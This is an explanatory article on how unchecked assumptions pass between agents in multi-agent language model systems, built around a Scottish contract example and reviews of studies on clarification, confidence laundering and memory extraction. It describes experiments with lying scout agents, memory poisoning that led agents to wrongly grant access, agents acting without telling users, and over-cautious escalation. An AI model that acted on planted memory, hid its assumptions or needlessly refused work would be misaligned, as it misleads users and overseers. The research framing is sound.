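# How unverified local assumptions spread through multi-agent language model systems

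## What a local assumption is, and how agents share context

A multi-agent language model system splits work among several language models, or several copies of one model, and combines their results. The models communicate mostly in text, so when one fills a gap in its information with a guess and writes it down as fact, the others may build on it. The guess may be harmless or even right, but a wrong guess can make the final result wrong even if every later step is sound.

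### Agents and what they can see

An *agent* here is a language model that does part of a task with its own instructions and its own material to read, often with tools such as a search engine. An *orchestrator* is the agent or ordinary program that divides the task and combines the results. *Context Engineering 2.0* (Hua, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a research system of this type. A lead agent makes a plan and sends out subagents, which may work in parallel, then summarises their interim results and decides whether to search further. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a report from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, notes that agents already work together efficiently when one can use another like a tool, sending it a prompt and getting back a response or a file.

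A model's *context* is all the text it receives for one call: the instructions, the request, any documents and any messages from other agents. The only other information the model has is the general knowledge it acquired in training.

Hua and colleagues use the word more widely. Following the computer scientist Anind Dey, they count as context any information that characterises the situation of the entities relevant to an interaction. They write it as a union, $C = \bigcup_{e} Char(e)$, where $e$ runs over those entities and $Char(e)$ is the set of information that characterises $e$. In this wide sense, a contract clause belongs to the context of a dispute even if nobody has opened the contract, but an agent that received only the client's email does not have the clause. The narrow sense is the useful one for predicting what an agent will write. *From Spark to Fire* (2026), a study of how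 errors spread between agents, uses this sense when it defines $c_i(t)$ as the full context from which agent $i$ generates its output $u_i(t)$ in round $t$. If the clause is missing from $c_i(t)$, the output can reflect it only by luck.

Designers have reasons to limit what each agent sees. Hua and colleagues cite an observation that AI coding performance often falls once the context window, the model's limited reading space, is more than about half full. They also describe Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in which each subagent has an isolated window, its own standing instructions and restricted tool permissions, so that its work does not clutter the main conversation. Several windows together can also hold more text than one. But with separate windows, an agent often sees the case only through another agent's account of it.

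That account is the *handoff*: the message, summary or record by which one agent passes work to another. In the simplest pattern that Hua and colleagues describe, the system puts the first agent's text, often condensed, into the next agent's prompt. Other systems exchange structured messages with fixed fields, such as task type, input data, output results and reasoning steps. Agents can also communicate indirectly through *shared memory*, a store that several of them read and write, within one task or across many. Entries typically carry a label with the author, time and data type. This label does not show whether anyone checked the entry or which cases it is about, though a designer could add both.

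Two experiments by Anthropic give some idea of how much agents depend on what other agents write for them. In one, a listener agent made ten to fifteen scored decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it could not observe. Its only information came from four scripted scouts whose reports partly overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody told the listener that a source might be unreliable. As the rate of lying rose, accuracy fell to about 0.62 for the Sonnet models, while the stronger Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85. Because the reports overlapped, a false one would sooner or later contradict an honest one. When one agent reads the client's email and the rest read only that agent's summary, they have no second report to check it against.

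The other experiment tested what happens when facts don't reach the whole group. Four agents chose between two options in scenarios like hiring or buying property. The facts they all had favoured the wrong option, and individual agents held the decisive facts. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents did so in about 85% of episodes, and groups of the other models in 17% to 36%, with 400 episodes per model. Both experiments used constructed puzzles and one company's models, and the first depended on a lying agent, which ordinary office work lacks. Still, the second shows that a group can choose wrongly even when its members together have all the necessary information.

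### An English time limit for a Scottish contract

Suppose a law firm uses three agents to handle new enquiries. A British company emails that a supplier broke a contract five and a half years ago, and asks whether it can still sue. The company does not mention which country's law governs the contract. No agent has opened the contract, which contains a clause choosing Scots law.

| Step | What the agent has to read | What it writes |
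|---|---|---|
| Intake agent | The company's email | A contract claim under English law; breach five and a half years ago |
| Research agent | The intake summary and the legislation | The time limit is six years |
| Drafting agent | The intake summary and the research note | The claim is in time |
| Entry in shared memory | The finished file | "client: English law" |

The research agent's answer is correct for the question it received. Section 5 of the Limitation Act 1980, which covers England and Wales, bars an action on a simple contract six years after the cause of action accrued. For most contract claims, the law firm Mills & Reeve explains, the six years run from the breach, even if the claimant learns of it later. On that basis, the company has six months left to sue.

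In Scotland, section 6 of the Prescription and Limitation (Scotland) Act 1973 ends an obligation after five continuous years in which the creditor has made no relevant claim and the debtor has not acknowledged the debt. Schedule 1 applies this rule to both damages and breach of contract. For damages, the five years start when the loss occurs, which in this example is the day of the breach, so the company's time ran out six months ago. The Scottish rule also extinguishes the obligation, whereas the English section stops the claimant from suing.

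Both texts are on the official UK legislation site, the English section with changes up to 12 May 2025 and the Scottish Act with changes up to 10 August 2026. The example leaves out both systems' exceptions. In Scotland, for instance, the five years may start later if the creditor could not reasonably have known of the loss, and the parties may agree before the period ends to extend it once, by up to a year.

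The wrong law leads to the wrong time limit because, under Article 12 of Regulation (EC) No 593/2008 (Rome I), which the UK keeps in its own version, the law governing a contract also governs the limitation of actions under it. The governing law is determined separately for each contract. The parties can choose it, a freedom the recitals call one of the cornerstones of the system. If they have not, it depends on the type of contract or, failing that, on the habitual residence of the party who supplies the characteristic performance. A British company can easily have one contract under English law and the next under Scots law, and describing the company as "British" does not indicate either one.

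### What makes a statement an assumption

A *local assumption* is a statement that one agent uses as a premise for a particular case without having checked it. The definition is based on how the agent's output uses the statement, so we can apply it without deciding what happens inside the model or whether the model has anything like a belief. "English law" in the intake summary is a local assumption because the summary presents it as settled, but nothing in the email establishes it.

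A local assumption overlaps with what researchers call hallucination, but the two are different. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) warns that unsupported information can affect later analyses, automated actions and human decisions, and that a hallucinated claim can spread beyond the agent that produced it. *From Spark to Fire* would count the intake summary among its "faithfulness errors", which include assertions that the context does not support. However, that study then follows a falsehood through the system, whereas an assumption may be true. If the contract had chosen English law, the advice would have been right even though no agent had read the contract. A test that only compared the final answer with the truth would count this as a success, and the agents would go on making unchecked assumptions for the next client.

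Unlike a local assumption, a retrieved fact has a source that another agent can check. If the intake agent had copied the clause from the contract, the summary might still be wrong, say because the document was an early draft, but another agent could return to the document and discover that. With an instruction, the person who gave it is responsible for the premise. If a partner at the firm tells the system to treat every enquiry as a matter of English law, the partner answers for that premise, and a later agent would be wrong to read the instruction as evidence of what the contract provides.

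The openly stated default is the hardest case to separate. "English law used because the email names no law; contract not seen" is as unchecked as the silent version and rests on no more information. But the research agent can now see that the contract hasn't been checked, so it can ask for the contract, or give both limits and leave the choice open. This advantage comes entirely from the wording of the handoff and lasts only as long as later agents keep that wording.

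### From the intake summary to the client

The assumption originates in the intake summary. Transmission occurs when the summary enters the research agent's context. Adoption occurs when the research agent relies on English law to pick the statute. *From Spark to Fire* defines adoption this way, as a claim becoming a commitment or a working premise in an agent's output rather than merely being repeated. The drafting agent also adopts the assumption, although the sentence "the claim is in time" never mentions English law. Storage is the entry in shared memory. Action occurs when the firm tells the company that it has another six months.

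Along this route the statement loses information, including its *verification status*, meaning whether someone observed, reported, inferred, assumed or checked it, and how. The intake summary already omits this, and the research note makes the omission harder to notice because it cites a real section of a real Act, which makes the file look well sourced. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), a study of how agents pool scattered evidence, recommends that systems distinguish first-hand evidence from repeated relaying. Its experiments involved a deceptive agent, and honest agents sometimes kept relaying the false evidence after the deceiver had left. The intake agent deceives nobody, but the drafting agent is in much the same position as those honest agents. It has two documents that rely on English law, but no agent has read the contract yet.

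The statement also loses its *scope*, meaning the client, matter, task and period it should apply to. The intake agent needed a premise about one contract, but the memory entry is about the client, so it covers every contract the company has or will have. This can happen without any agent reasoning badly. Hua and colleagues describe memory systems that extract key facts into a fixed form, such as a map with a node for each person or item and a list of its properties. If the form has a place for facts about clients but none for facts about single contracts, "English law" will go under the client. When the company returns with a different contract, the intake agent may find the question of governing law already answered.

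Whether "the claim is in time" is true also depends on the *date*. Even if English law did govern the contract, the statement would be false six months later. A timestamp on the memory entry helps only partly, because it shows when the statement was written but not how long it will hold. The law can also change. Since 28 February 2025, the Scottish Act has contained a presumption that a disputed obligation has expired unless the creditor proves otherwise. A 2024 note on Scots time limits would not mention that presumption, however carefully somebody checked it then.

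## Why agents assume instead of asking

A request is *underspecified* when it leaves out information that determines the right answer. The client's email in the example is underspecified because the time limit depends on the governing law, which the email does not name. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from ambiguity. An ambiguous request has several readings, each of which can be answered completely, but an underspecified request has no answer until somebody supplies the missing information. The person asking often does not know that this information matters.

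An agent can respond to such a request in four ways. It can ask the client which law the contract names. It can look this up, if it has access to the contract. It can state an assumption and proceed, as in "if English law governs, the limit is six years from the breach, so you have six months left to sue". Or it can assume silently, as the intake agent did. Asking and looking it up both supply the missing fact, while stating an assumption at least shows the next reader that the fact is missing, which a silent assumption hides.

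Agents may assume instead of asking partly because of how they are trained. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, point out that developers train language models mainly to answer questions, which teaches the models little about when to ask one.

### Which country's rules a model supplies

Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, tested what models do when the answer depends on the country but the prompt doesn't name one. They wrote 60 short phrases about public rules and services, such as "Tax filing and payment procedures", in both English and Mandarin Chinese. None of the phrases named a country, statute or agency. Four models from US developers (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B) and three from Chinese developers (DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3.5 9B) responded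 to every phrase under three conditions: no added instruction, an instruction to be a helpful assistant and answer concisely, and an instruction to give only a single answer. One bilingual annotator read all 2,520 responses without knowing which model had written each one, and recorded whose rules each response mainly used.

When the instruction demanded a single answer, 74.5% of responses to English input used a US framework and 53.3% of responses to Chinese input used a Chinese one. Wang and Suresh give most results separately for US and Chinese developers. Pooled over all seven models, their figures come to the following percentages, with 420 responses in each row:

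| Input language | Instruction | US rules | Chinese rules | One other jurisdiction | Several countries, or none in particular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | None added | 24 | 4 | 1 | 72 |
| English | Helpful and concise | 25 | 1 | 1 | 73 |
| English | Single answer | 75 | 1 | 16 | 9 |
| Chinese | None added | 1 | 51 | 0 | 48 |
| Chinese | Helpful and concise | 1 | 45 | 0 | 53 |
| Chinese | Single answer | 2 | 53 | 1 | 43 |

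In English, the models mostly did not specify a country until the instruction required it, and then the share of US answers tripled. In Chinese, about half the responses used Chinese rules even without that requirement. All seven models favored US rules in English and Chinese rules in Chinese under all three conditions.

These figures are not error rates, because no phrase has a correct country. An answer about US tax is right for a reader in Ohio but wrong for one in Leeds. The phrases also look more like encyclopedia headings than client emails, which usually contain some hint of a place. Wang and Suresh call them diagnostic probes, not a sample of real queries.

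The labels record which country a response assumed, but not whether it stated that assumption. A response that began "assuming you are in the United States" would get the same label as one that described US tax without comment. Responses that asked for the country have no separate label, so the audit does not measure how often models ask. A second coder independently labelled 150 responses and agreed with the first on 83.3% of them.

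The difference between languages is an association and may not be caused by language itself, because the two versions of a phrase also differ in wording and providers may add hidden instructions for different markets. Wang and Suresh suggest that phrases like "income tax" often appear near mentions of US institutions in English training text, but their design cannot separate this effect from those of later training or translation. The association may be enough to concern a designer, because a model may treat the language of an email as evidence of which law applies. English is poor evidence of that, since people use it to write about English, Scots and US law.

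The default appears less often with real queries. In *WILDSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small Gemini 3.1 model answer English questions that people had asked chatbots. Another model judged that about 9% of answers without web search, and 13% with it, fell back on US laws, institutions or norms even though the question gave no sign of a country. Many of the questions do not depend on a country, so the 9% is not comparable with the 74.5%. Search reduced the problem for the Gemini model but not overall. This is not very surprising, since a search engine can find any country's tax law but not where the person asking lives.

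### How often agents ask

Research agents, which plan searches, read sources and write long reports with citations, seldom ask for missing information. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) began with two weeks of real queries from three junior researchers. In 176 cases, the final query included information missing from the first attempt, most often (45%) the scope, such as the period, place or population. A language model then removed or blurred the same kinds of information in queries from three existing benchmarks, and two of the authors checked the results. Two specialised research agents, DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch, and GPT-5.4 with search tools answered both the full and the reduced queries.

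Wen and colleagues used GPT-5.4 mini to sort the responses to the reduced queries by whether the agent asked for clarification, stated an assumption and went on, or showed no sign of noticing a gap. Its labels agreed closely with human labels on 192 responses (a kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

When only the scope was missing, DR Tulu and Tongyi never asked, and GPT-5.4 asked in at most 1.7% of runs on any benchmark. In 57% to 97% of runs, depending on the agent and benchmark, the agent showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. When the queries lacked all the kinds of information at once, GPT-5.4 asked in 13% to 18% of runs, and the other two asked in 2% or fewer. The scope result is the closest to the client's case because governing law is a matter of scope.

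Agents gave worse answers when information was missing from the query. On one benchmark, their scores against the original question fell by 60% to 65% when all of it was missing. But for the two agents whose citations Wen and colleagues could check, the cited documents supported the claims about as often as before. In one case, the full question was about an inhaled drug for bleeding after tonsil surgery. When the query didn't mention surgery, DR Tulu wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score dropped from 0.83 to 0.42. Similarly, the research agent's note on the Limitation Act cites a real source but answers a question the client didn't ask.

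In some cases of "no recognition", the agent had no sign that anything was missing. For example, a question about the drug and bleeding in general is reasonable, and nothing in it signals that a mention of surgery is missing. In three of four conditions, runs in which agents stated an assumption lost more quality than runs in which they noticed nothing. This doesn't show that stating assumptions does harm, because the agents chose when to state one, and Wen and colleagues suggest that they did so in the harder cases. The scores also don't measure the main benefit of stating an assumption, which is that a reader can see it and correct it.

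Pu and colleagues took tasks in tool use, office work and software repair that agents could complete at least in part, and had a model delete one or two pieces of information from each. A deletion can leave another valid task, as when "find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes "find all users", so they ran agents on the variants repeatedly and discarded any where this had happened. Of the 285 variants they kept, agents failed every time on 121, had mixed outcomes on 94, and reliably inferred what was missing on 70.

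Five models then attempted each variant three times, with and without a tool for questioning a simulated user who knew the deleted details. A variant counted as solved if at least one attempt succeeded. On the tool-use tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved all the originals, 47% of the variants without the tool, and 78% with it. GPT-5.2 solved 100%, 42% and 74%, respectively, and asked questions in 97% of trials. On software repair, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of trials and its solve rate rose from 69% to 91%, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% and did not improve, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

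Three attempts give an agent three chances to guess, so a firm that runs its system once would probably see more failures. The simulated user, unlike most clients, was also always available and always right about the deleted details. Pu and colleagues chose the mix of variants, so their results can't show how often real requests have critical gaps.

Instructions strongly affected how often an agent asked questions. On the tool-use tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions over 300 trials when its instructions described a user who was waiting to help and added "Do not guess". It asked 124 when the instructions described a busy executive and told it to make reasonable assumptions about minor details. Being able to ask raised partial progress on the tasks by 25.6 percentage points under the first instructions and by 16.7 under the second. Some silent assumptions therefore result from instructions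 that the operator wrote and can change.

Pu and colleagues also observed that vague wording can be worse than omission. Agents often made a confident wrong assumption when given a phrase such as "the file", but sometimes noticed that something was missing when the detail was deleted completely. "British company" could mislead them in the same way, since it seems to specify the governing law but does not.

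The newest models are more careful, at least when they are shown that more than one record matches a request. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents requests such as cancelling a named person's flight reservation when two reservations matched the name. In one version, the search displayed one reservation but reported a total of two. Across 36 earlier agents, the agent acted anyway in 54% of runs. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra always opened the second record and then never acted. In another version, the search returned only the first match, without a total or a warning, and the same three models acted in 93% to 100% of runs.

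### What dividing the task adds

The behaviour of the newest models behind the uninformative search follows from a simple bound. Zhao and colleagues call two situations observationally equivalent if nothing the agent may read differs between them. In that case, they show, any agent has the same probability of acting before its first question in both:

$$P(\text{act before asking} \mid \text{situation 1}) = P(\text{act before asking} \mid \text{situation 2})$$

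The argument is about searches, but it holds for any restricted view, including a handoff. Suppose the intake summary reads "a contract claim under English law" whether the contract specifies English or Scots law. The research agent will then answer "six years" equally often in both cases. A better model might ask more often, but it would still ask equally often in both. To treat the cases differently, the agent must receive an answer to its question or see the contract.

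An orchestrator sees the whole request, but each worker sees only the brief the orchestrator writes for it. The worker therefore lacks everything the orchestrator lacked, plus whatever the brief left out. If the brief doesn't mention governing law, the worker cannot tell whether the client never specified it, the orchestrator thought it obvious, or another worker is handling it. Often the worker cannot contact the client, so its question goes to the orchestrator, which may reply with its own guess. Briefs also tend to ask for one definite result, such as "find the time limit". In the jurisdiction audit, an instruction of that kind tripled the share of US answers in English.

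Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued in 2025 that agents' actions carry implicit decisions, and that conflicts between those decisions cause problems. If one worker drafts a letter under English law while another calculates the deadline under Scots law, each has decided which law governs without saying so. This conflict may become apparent when the orchestrator combines the results. But copies of one model are likely to share a default, in which case they produce a consistent file based on the same guess.

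In Anthropic's experiment with scattered facts, one fully informed agent did better than the groups, which supports the argument somewhat but does not settle it. Dividing the work can also remove assumptions, for instance when a worker has access to the contract and the orchestrator does not. The experiments on asking all tested single agents, so they do not measure how many assumptions a handoff adds. Attaching the client's email to the brief is an easy precaution that lets the worker at least see that the client never mentioned a governing law.

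### When a question is worth its cost

Neither people nor agents can work without making assumptions. Zhao and colleagues cite the philosopher David Lewis, who observed that a listener supplies what a speaker takes for granted "provided that nobody objects". The 70 variants in which agents reliably inferred the missing detail show that many gaps are harmless. Agents can also ask too much. A model that judged GPT-5.2's questions found over-clarification in 38% of the trials in which GPT-5.2 asked any.

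But Lewis's condition matters because a client can only object to an assumption it hears. The company in the example never sees the intake summary, so its silence does not count as agreement. The aim is to find the assumptions that would cause more trouble than asking a question, not to remove every assumption.

Let $p$ be the probability that an assumption is wrong, $L$ the hours of rework if it is, and $c$ the cost of asking, also in hours. Proceeding without asking has an expected loss of $pL$, so if the answer settles the matter, a question pays when

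$$c < pL.$$

With a 25% chance of error and eight hours of rework, the expected loss is two hours. If asking a question takes the client and the firm 15 minutes in total, it saves an hour and three quarters on average. A question that short would save time on average whenever the chance of error was above 0.25/8, or about 3%.

The expected loss grows with each downstream task that relies on the assumption. If $n$ later tasks each add $r$ hours of rework, the expected loss becomes $p(L + nr)$. With three such tasks at four hours each, it is 0.25 × (8 + 12) = 5 hours. The chance of error is still 25%, because all the tasks fail together. This favours asking before the first handoff, since a later check can catch the mistake only after some of the work is done.

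The same calculation applies to the other responses. Opening the contract may take less time than asking and give a more reliable answer, since a client might only reply "English law, I think". If an answer settles the matter only half the time, asking prevents one hour of expected loss instead of two. Stating the assumption takes only a sentence, and it leaves $p$ unchanged but reduces $L$ if someone notices the error early.

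The loss can be far greater than the hours of rework. Suppose the breach occurred four and a half years ago. Under English law the company would have eighteen months left to sue, but under Scots law it has six months. If it relies on advice based on English law and waits a year, it loses the claim, which rework cannot recover.

Estimating $p$ is harder. An agent that doesn't notice a gap acts as if $p$ were zero, as happened in most of the runs in the study of research agents. When a firm can foresee a gap, a fixed rule is safer than the agent's own estimate. For example, the firm could require that no agent researches a time limit until the file shows who established the governing law and how.

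Published methods for deciding when to ask tend to cover only part of this calculation. Deng and colleagues trained a small model to insert questions into simulated customer-service tasks, and rewarded each question by how far the answer moved the model towards the user's real goal. If $G$ is that goal, written as $T$ tokens (words or pieces of words), $x$ the conversation so far, $Q$ the question and $A$ the answer, the reward is

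$$R = \frac{1}{T}\big[\log P(G \mid x, Q, A) - \log P(G \mid x)\big].$$

A question that tells the model nothing new receives a reward of about zero. In the main comparison, the average success rate rose from 15.4% with no questions to 17.8% with the trained model, which intervened 1.3 times per task. The same model without this training intervened 4.2 times per task and succeeded 14.9% of the time, slightly less often than with no questions. The gain therefore depended on the quality of the questions. But the reward includes neither $L$ nor $c$, so a question about governing law and a question about the tone of a letter receive the same reward if they shift the probabilities equally.

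Pu and colleagues measure the gain in success per question asked, and leave a full comparison of the benefits and drawbacks of asking to future work. On the tool-use tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.17 on this measure and GPT-5.2 scored 0.07, although both gained 32 percentage points from being able to ask. The measure helps identify an agent that wastes its user's time, but it is a poor target on its own, because an agent can raise its score by asking one excellent question and skipping several others that were worth asking.

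Zhao and colleagues propose a rule without probabilities. An agent may act only if, for each claim the action depends on, it has seen that the claim holds, the user has settled it, or the agent discloses it while the action can still be undone. This rule forbids a silent assumption with a 1% risk and little at stake, which the expected-loss calculation would allow. Strictness can make agents too cautious. When Zhao and colleagues told agents to do only what the user's words authorised, the share of runs in which the earlier agents acted despite a reported second match fell from 54% to 9%, but most agents also became much less willing to act when there was only one match and acting was right. Designers can't count on disclosure either. In a test where the action was reversible, 11 of the 12 earlier agents that acted despite the second match told the user in at most half of those runs.

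For legal work, some evaluators penalize a model more for overlooking a missing fact than for raising a false alarm. *Thomson* (2026), a report on the continued training of language models, includes a test in which a model must identify the facts missing from a legal query, such as which state's law applies when a goat injures two farmhands. The score is an F2 measure, $5PR/(4P+R)$, where $R$ is the share of missing facts the model identified and $P$ is the share of its flags that were correct. A model that identifies every missing fact but raises an equal number of false alarms scores 0.83, whereas one that raises no false alarms but overlooks half the missing facts scores 0.56.

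Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position: Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, go further and would give a high-risk answer no credit for its choice of response if it states an unsupported deadline as settled law. They have tried their labels only on answers they wrote themselves, so the scheme doesn't yet show how real systems perform. The scheme allows an answer to combine several responses. For example, the firm could tell the company that the limit is six years under English law and five under Scots law, warn that the claim may already have expired, and ask which law the contract names.

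## How a tentative statement becomes a flat one

Suppose the intake agent this time notices that the client's email doesn't name the governing law, and writes "probably English law, to be confirmed". The note may then pass through a summary, a form and a memory store, any of which can drop the qualifiers even though nobody has opened the contract.

Summaries drop hedges because they have to be shorter than the original. An orchestrator that condenses a page of intake notes to one line might write "contract claim, English law, breach five and a half years ago", even if the notes said "probably English law, to be confirmed". The line reads naturally without "probably", so the omission is hard to notice. Cutting "to be confirmed" does more damage, because it also removes the instruction to check the contract.

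A structured field may have no room for a hedge. If the firm's case file has a required field for governing law that accepts only the name of a country, an agent that thinks the answer is probably England has to enter "England", just as it would if it had read that in the signed contract.

A memory store then turns the file into a sentence that later agents can retrieve, such as "English law governs the supplier contract". An agent that finds this sentence a month later doesn't have the note or the email, so it can't tell that the statement began as a guess.

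### Why a handoff forces a commitment

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) named this process in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*. An uncertain decision becomes a well-formed query, field or answer, and later agents trust it more than they should. The paper attributes this to the interface, the format in which one component passes work to another. A search tool needs one query and a form needs one value, so an agent has to commit to one before it has resolved its uncertainty.

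They describe the agent's state as a probability distribution $\pi$ over the things it might pass on. The interface $\Phi$ keeps only one of them, for instance the most probable:

$$y^* = \Phi(\pi).$$

In the paper's example, one agent gives its preferred search query a probability of 0.95. Another gives the same query 0.36, and gives two alternatives 0.34 and 0.30. Both agents send the same query. If the three options were English, Scots and Northern Irish law, both would enter "England", even though the second would give English law less than an even chance of being right.

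The entropy $H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y)\log_2 \pi(y)$ measures how widely the probability is spread. It is 0.33 bits for the first agent and 1.58 bits for the second, which is almost the maximum for three options. The single entry has an entropy of zero in both cases. If the next agent estimates the risk from the entry alone, its estimate $g(y^*)$ must be the same in both cases.

The next agent can still settle the question by opening the contract, and Shi and colleagues accept that later checks are useful and often necessary. But an agent given fifty entries can't tell which ones the earlier agent doubted, so it doesn't know which to check first.

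Shi and colleagues' remedy is to send a second item with the entry, making the handoff $(y^*, z)$, where $z$ expresses the uncertainty. This item could be a number or a sentence, but they favour "latent uncertainty", which comes from the model's hidden states, the internal numerical values from which it generates text.

One experiment compared four kinds of handoff using Qwen-1.5B, a small open model that answered trivia-style questions after a web search. The model answered each question 20 times. The answers were grouped by meaning, and the question was labelled uncertain if they were widely scattered. A second component then predicted this label from the handoff. Its accuracy was measured by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random uncertain case above a random stable one, where 0.5 is chance. The final answer alone gave 0.618. Adding a numerical score raised this to 0.667, a description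 in words to 0.785, and the hidden state to 0.874.

This test shows that a later component can detect the first model's hesitation, but not that it would then decide well. Shi and colleagues also report that several models were less overconfident when they received an uncertainty signal. But the comparison of ways to carry that signal used only one small model. A firm that rents a commercial model usually has no access to its hidden states, but it could use a written description, which achieved about two-thirds of the improvement that the hidden state did.

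The method also misses confident guesses. A model that answers "English law" in all 20 samples counts as certain, even if it has no evidence. Latent uncertainty might therefore preserve the doubt in "probably English law", but it would give no warning about the original intake agent, which did not detect the gap.

### Memory stores that rewrite what people said

Memory products such as mem0 and LangMem use a language model to extract facts from conversations and store them as separate statements. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested what agents do with these statements. In the main task, access control, an agent had to grant or deny requests from a fictional employee, Alice, according to the clearance level in its memory, or escalate them if it could not reliably determine that level. From lowest to highest, the levels were viewer, editor, admin and owner.

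In the most relevant experiment, which had no attacker, someone mentioned early in each conversation that Alice was an admin, and unrelated talk followed. Her clearance was later only viewer. When the conversation included this correction, both memory products, mem0 and LangMem, recorded it, and the agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrongly granted none of 16 requests. When the correction happened outside the conversation, both products still listed her as an admin in all four conversations. The agent then wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests (69%) with mem0 and 12 of 16 (75%) with LangMem. According to Kwon, it granted every request above Alice's real level, so the percentages mainly reflect how many such requests the test contained.

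The same failure could happen without anyone lying or guessing. For example, a client could tell the firm that English law governs its supply contract, then renew the contract under Scots law without mentioning the change.

However, the 69% and 75% do not measure the harm from losing a hedge. The remark about Alice was true when somebody made it, so even a faithful record would have gone out of date. The experiment also did not include a store that keeps the original words. The records show that rewriting can make a date unusable. In one example, mem0 dated the promotion "around June 19, 2026", which a later agent could compare with the current date. LangMem wrote "last week", which is useless to an agent that doesn't know when the conversation took place.

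In another experiment, Kwon planted a false remark, such as "FYI Alice got bumped up to admin yesterday", and tested a verbatim store alongside both products. Both products turned all five wordings of the remark into free-standing facts, while the verbatim store kept each one as written and labelled it as coming from a user. Of the five models tested, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped wrongly granting requests when it was given the original words. The other four still granted 72%, the same as with mem0.

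The five wordings of these remarks are casual rather than doubtful, and none contains a word like "probably", though Kwon calls them hedged. mem0 and LangMem mostly removed the speaker and the offhand setting. A smaller test of another product, Zep, covered real hedges, with 12 subjects for each type. Zep stored no flat fact from "probably an admin", but it stored one from 11 of 12 rumours and from all 12 claims that named a speaker. On this evidence, the hedge in "probably English law" might survive in Zep, while "the client says English law" would become a flat statement. Zep also keeps the original remark.

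Hedges are lost partly because of how the extracting model is prompted. Kwon's default prompt asked it for short standalone facts that a later agent could rely on. When a revised prompt told the model to keep any hedge, attribution or sign of recency, wrong grants based on hearsay fell from 45% to 10%, and escalations rose from 35% to 70%. Agents still acted, without escalating, on memories that came from confident statements. A firm could try the same change in an afternoon, although some hedges still disappeared under the revised prompt.

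### Wording and source

To separate the effect of wording from that of source, Kwon put seven versions of the false claim directly into the agent's prompt. The table shows the percentage of requests each model wrongly granted, with 72 requests per version.

| Version of the claim | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat statement | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
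| Flat, "a user states" | 81 | 47 | 79 | 81 | 81 |
| Flat, "system of record" | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| "Probably" | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 24 |
| "Rumor has it" | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "A user thinks" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Recorded but never verified" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The repeated 81% shows that the agents took the claim at face value. The figure itself comes from the mix of requests, so the five matching results are not independent measurements. Attributing a flat claim to an ordinary user made only Haiku noticeably more careful, and falsely citing the official "system of record" had the same effect as citing no source. The table can't show whether an official source adds trust, because agents given the flat statement alone already granted everything an admin could have.

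Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, did find that citing an authority makes a claim more persuasive. They gave 18 open models false claims in 19 forms, such as "According to the World Factbook, the capital of France is London". Appeals to authority were among the most persuasive forms, while weak wording ("might be") and reports of someone's belief were among the least. Their result may differ from Kwon's because these claims contradicted well-known facts, so the models had a reason to doubt them that an authority could help overcome. A model has no prior knowledge of Alice's clearance or of a client's contract, so it may accept a flat statement about either without any appeal to authority.

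Hedges also differ in strength. In a further test, four of Kwon's five models granted as many requests after "reportedly" as after the flat statement. In explaining these decisions, GPT-4o-mini and Llama never treated the word as a sign of doubt. Sonnet did so in 18 of 19 explanations but still granted the request. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen granted an average of 13% of requests across "probably", "may" and "might", which implies that nearly all the wrong grants came from "probably". The stronger GPT-5.4 granted none after these three words and only 5% after hearsay, so better models may be less prone to this error.

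"Probably" was even less effective in a second task, where agents approved expenses against an inflated budget figure. It made only Haiku much more careful. Stating that nobody had ever reconciled the figure worked better, reducing wrong approvals to 5% or less in every model. The intake agent would therefore do better to write "English law assumed; nobody has seen the contract" than "probably English law".

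### Tags, distrust and a second source

A designer might leave the stored statement unchanged and attach a warning. Kwon compared three versions of a false clearance: the bare statement, the statement with a tag marking it as recorded earlier and never checked, and the statement with an instruction not to trust it. To see whether the warnings caused needless escalation, Kwon then repeated the test with a correct clearance, which gave no reason to escalate. All figures are percentages.

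| Model | Wrong grants, no warning | Wrong grants, tag | Wrong grants, distrust | Needless escalations, tag | Needless escalations, distrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 77 | 18 | 0 | 42 | 100 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 77 | 33 | 0 | 74 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77 | 71 | 0 | 19 | 100 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77 | 77 | 0 | 14 | 100 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 77 | 77 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The tag prevented most of Sonnet's errors but none of Qwen's or GPT-4o-mini's, so a firm can't assume that a tag that works with one model will work with another. The tag also made Haiku escalate about three-quarters of the requests it should have decided itself.

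Kwon's explanation is that agents can ignore a tag beside a confident statement, whereas a hedge inside the statement changes what it claims. This fits some of the results. But in the budget task, much the same wording about an unreconciled figure worked well in one experiment and failed with GPT-4o-mini in another, so the position of the warning probably doesn't fully explain the results.

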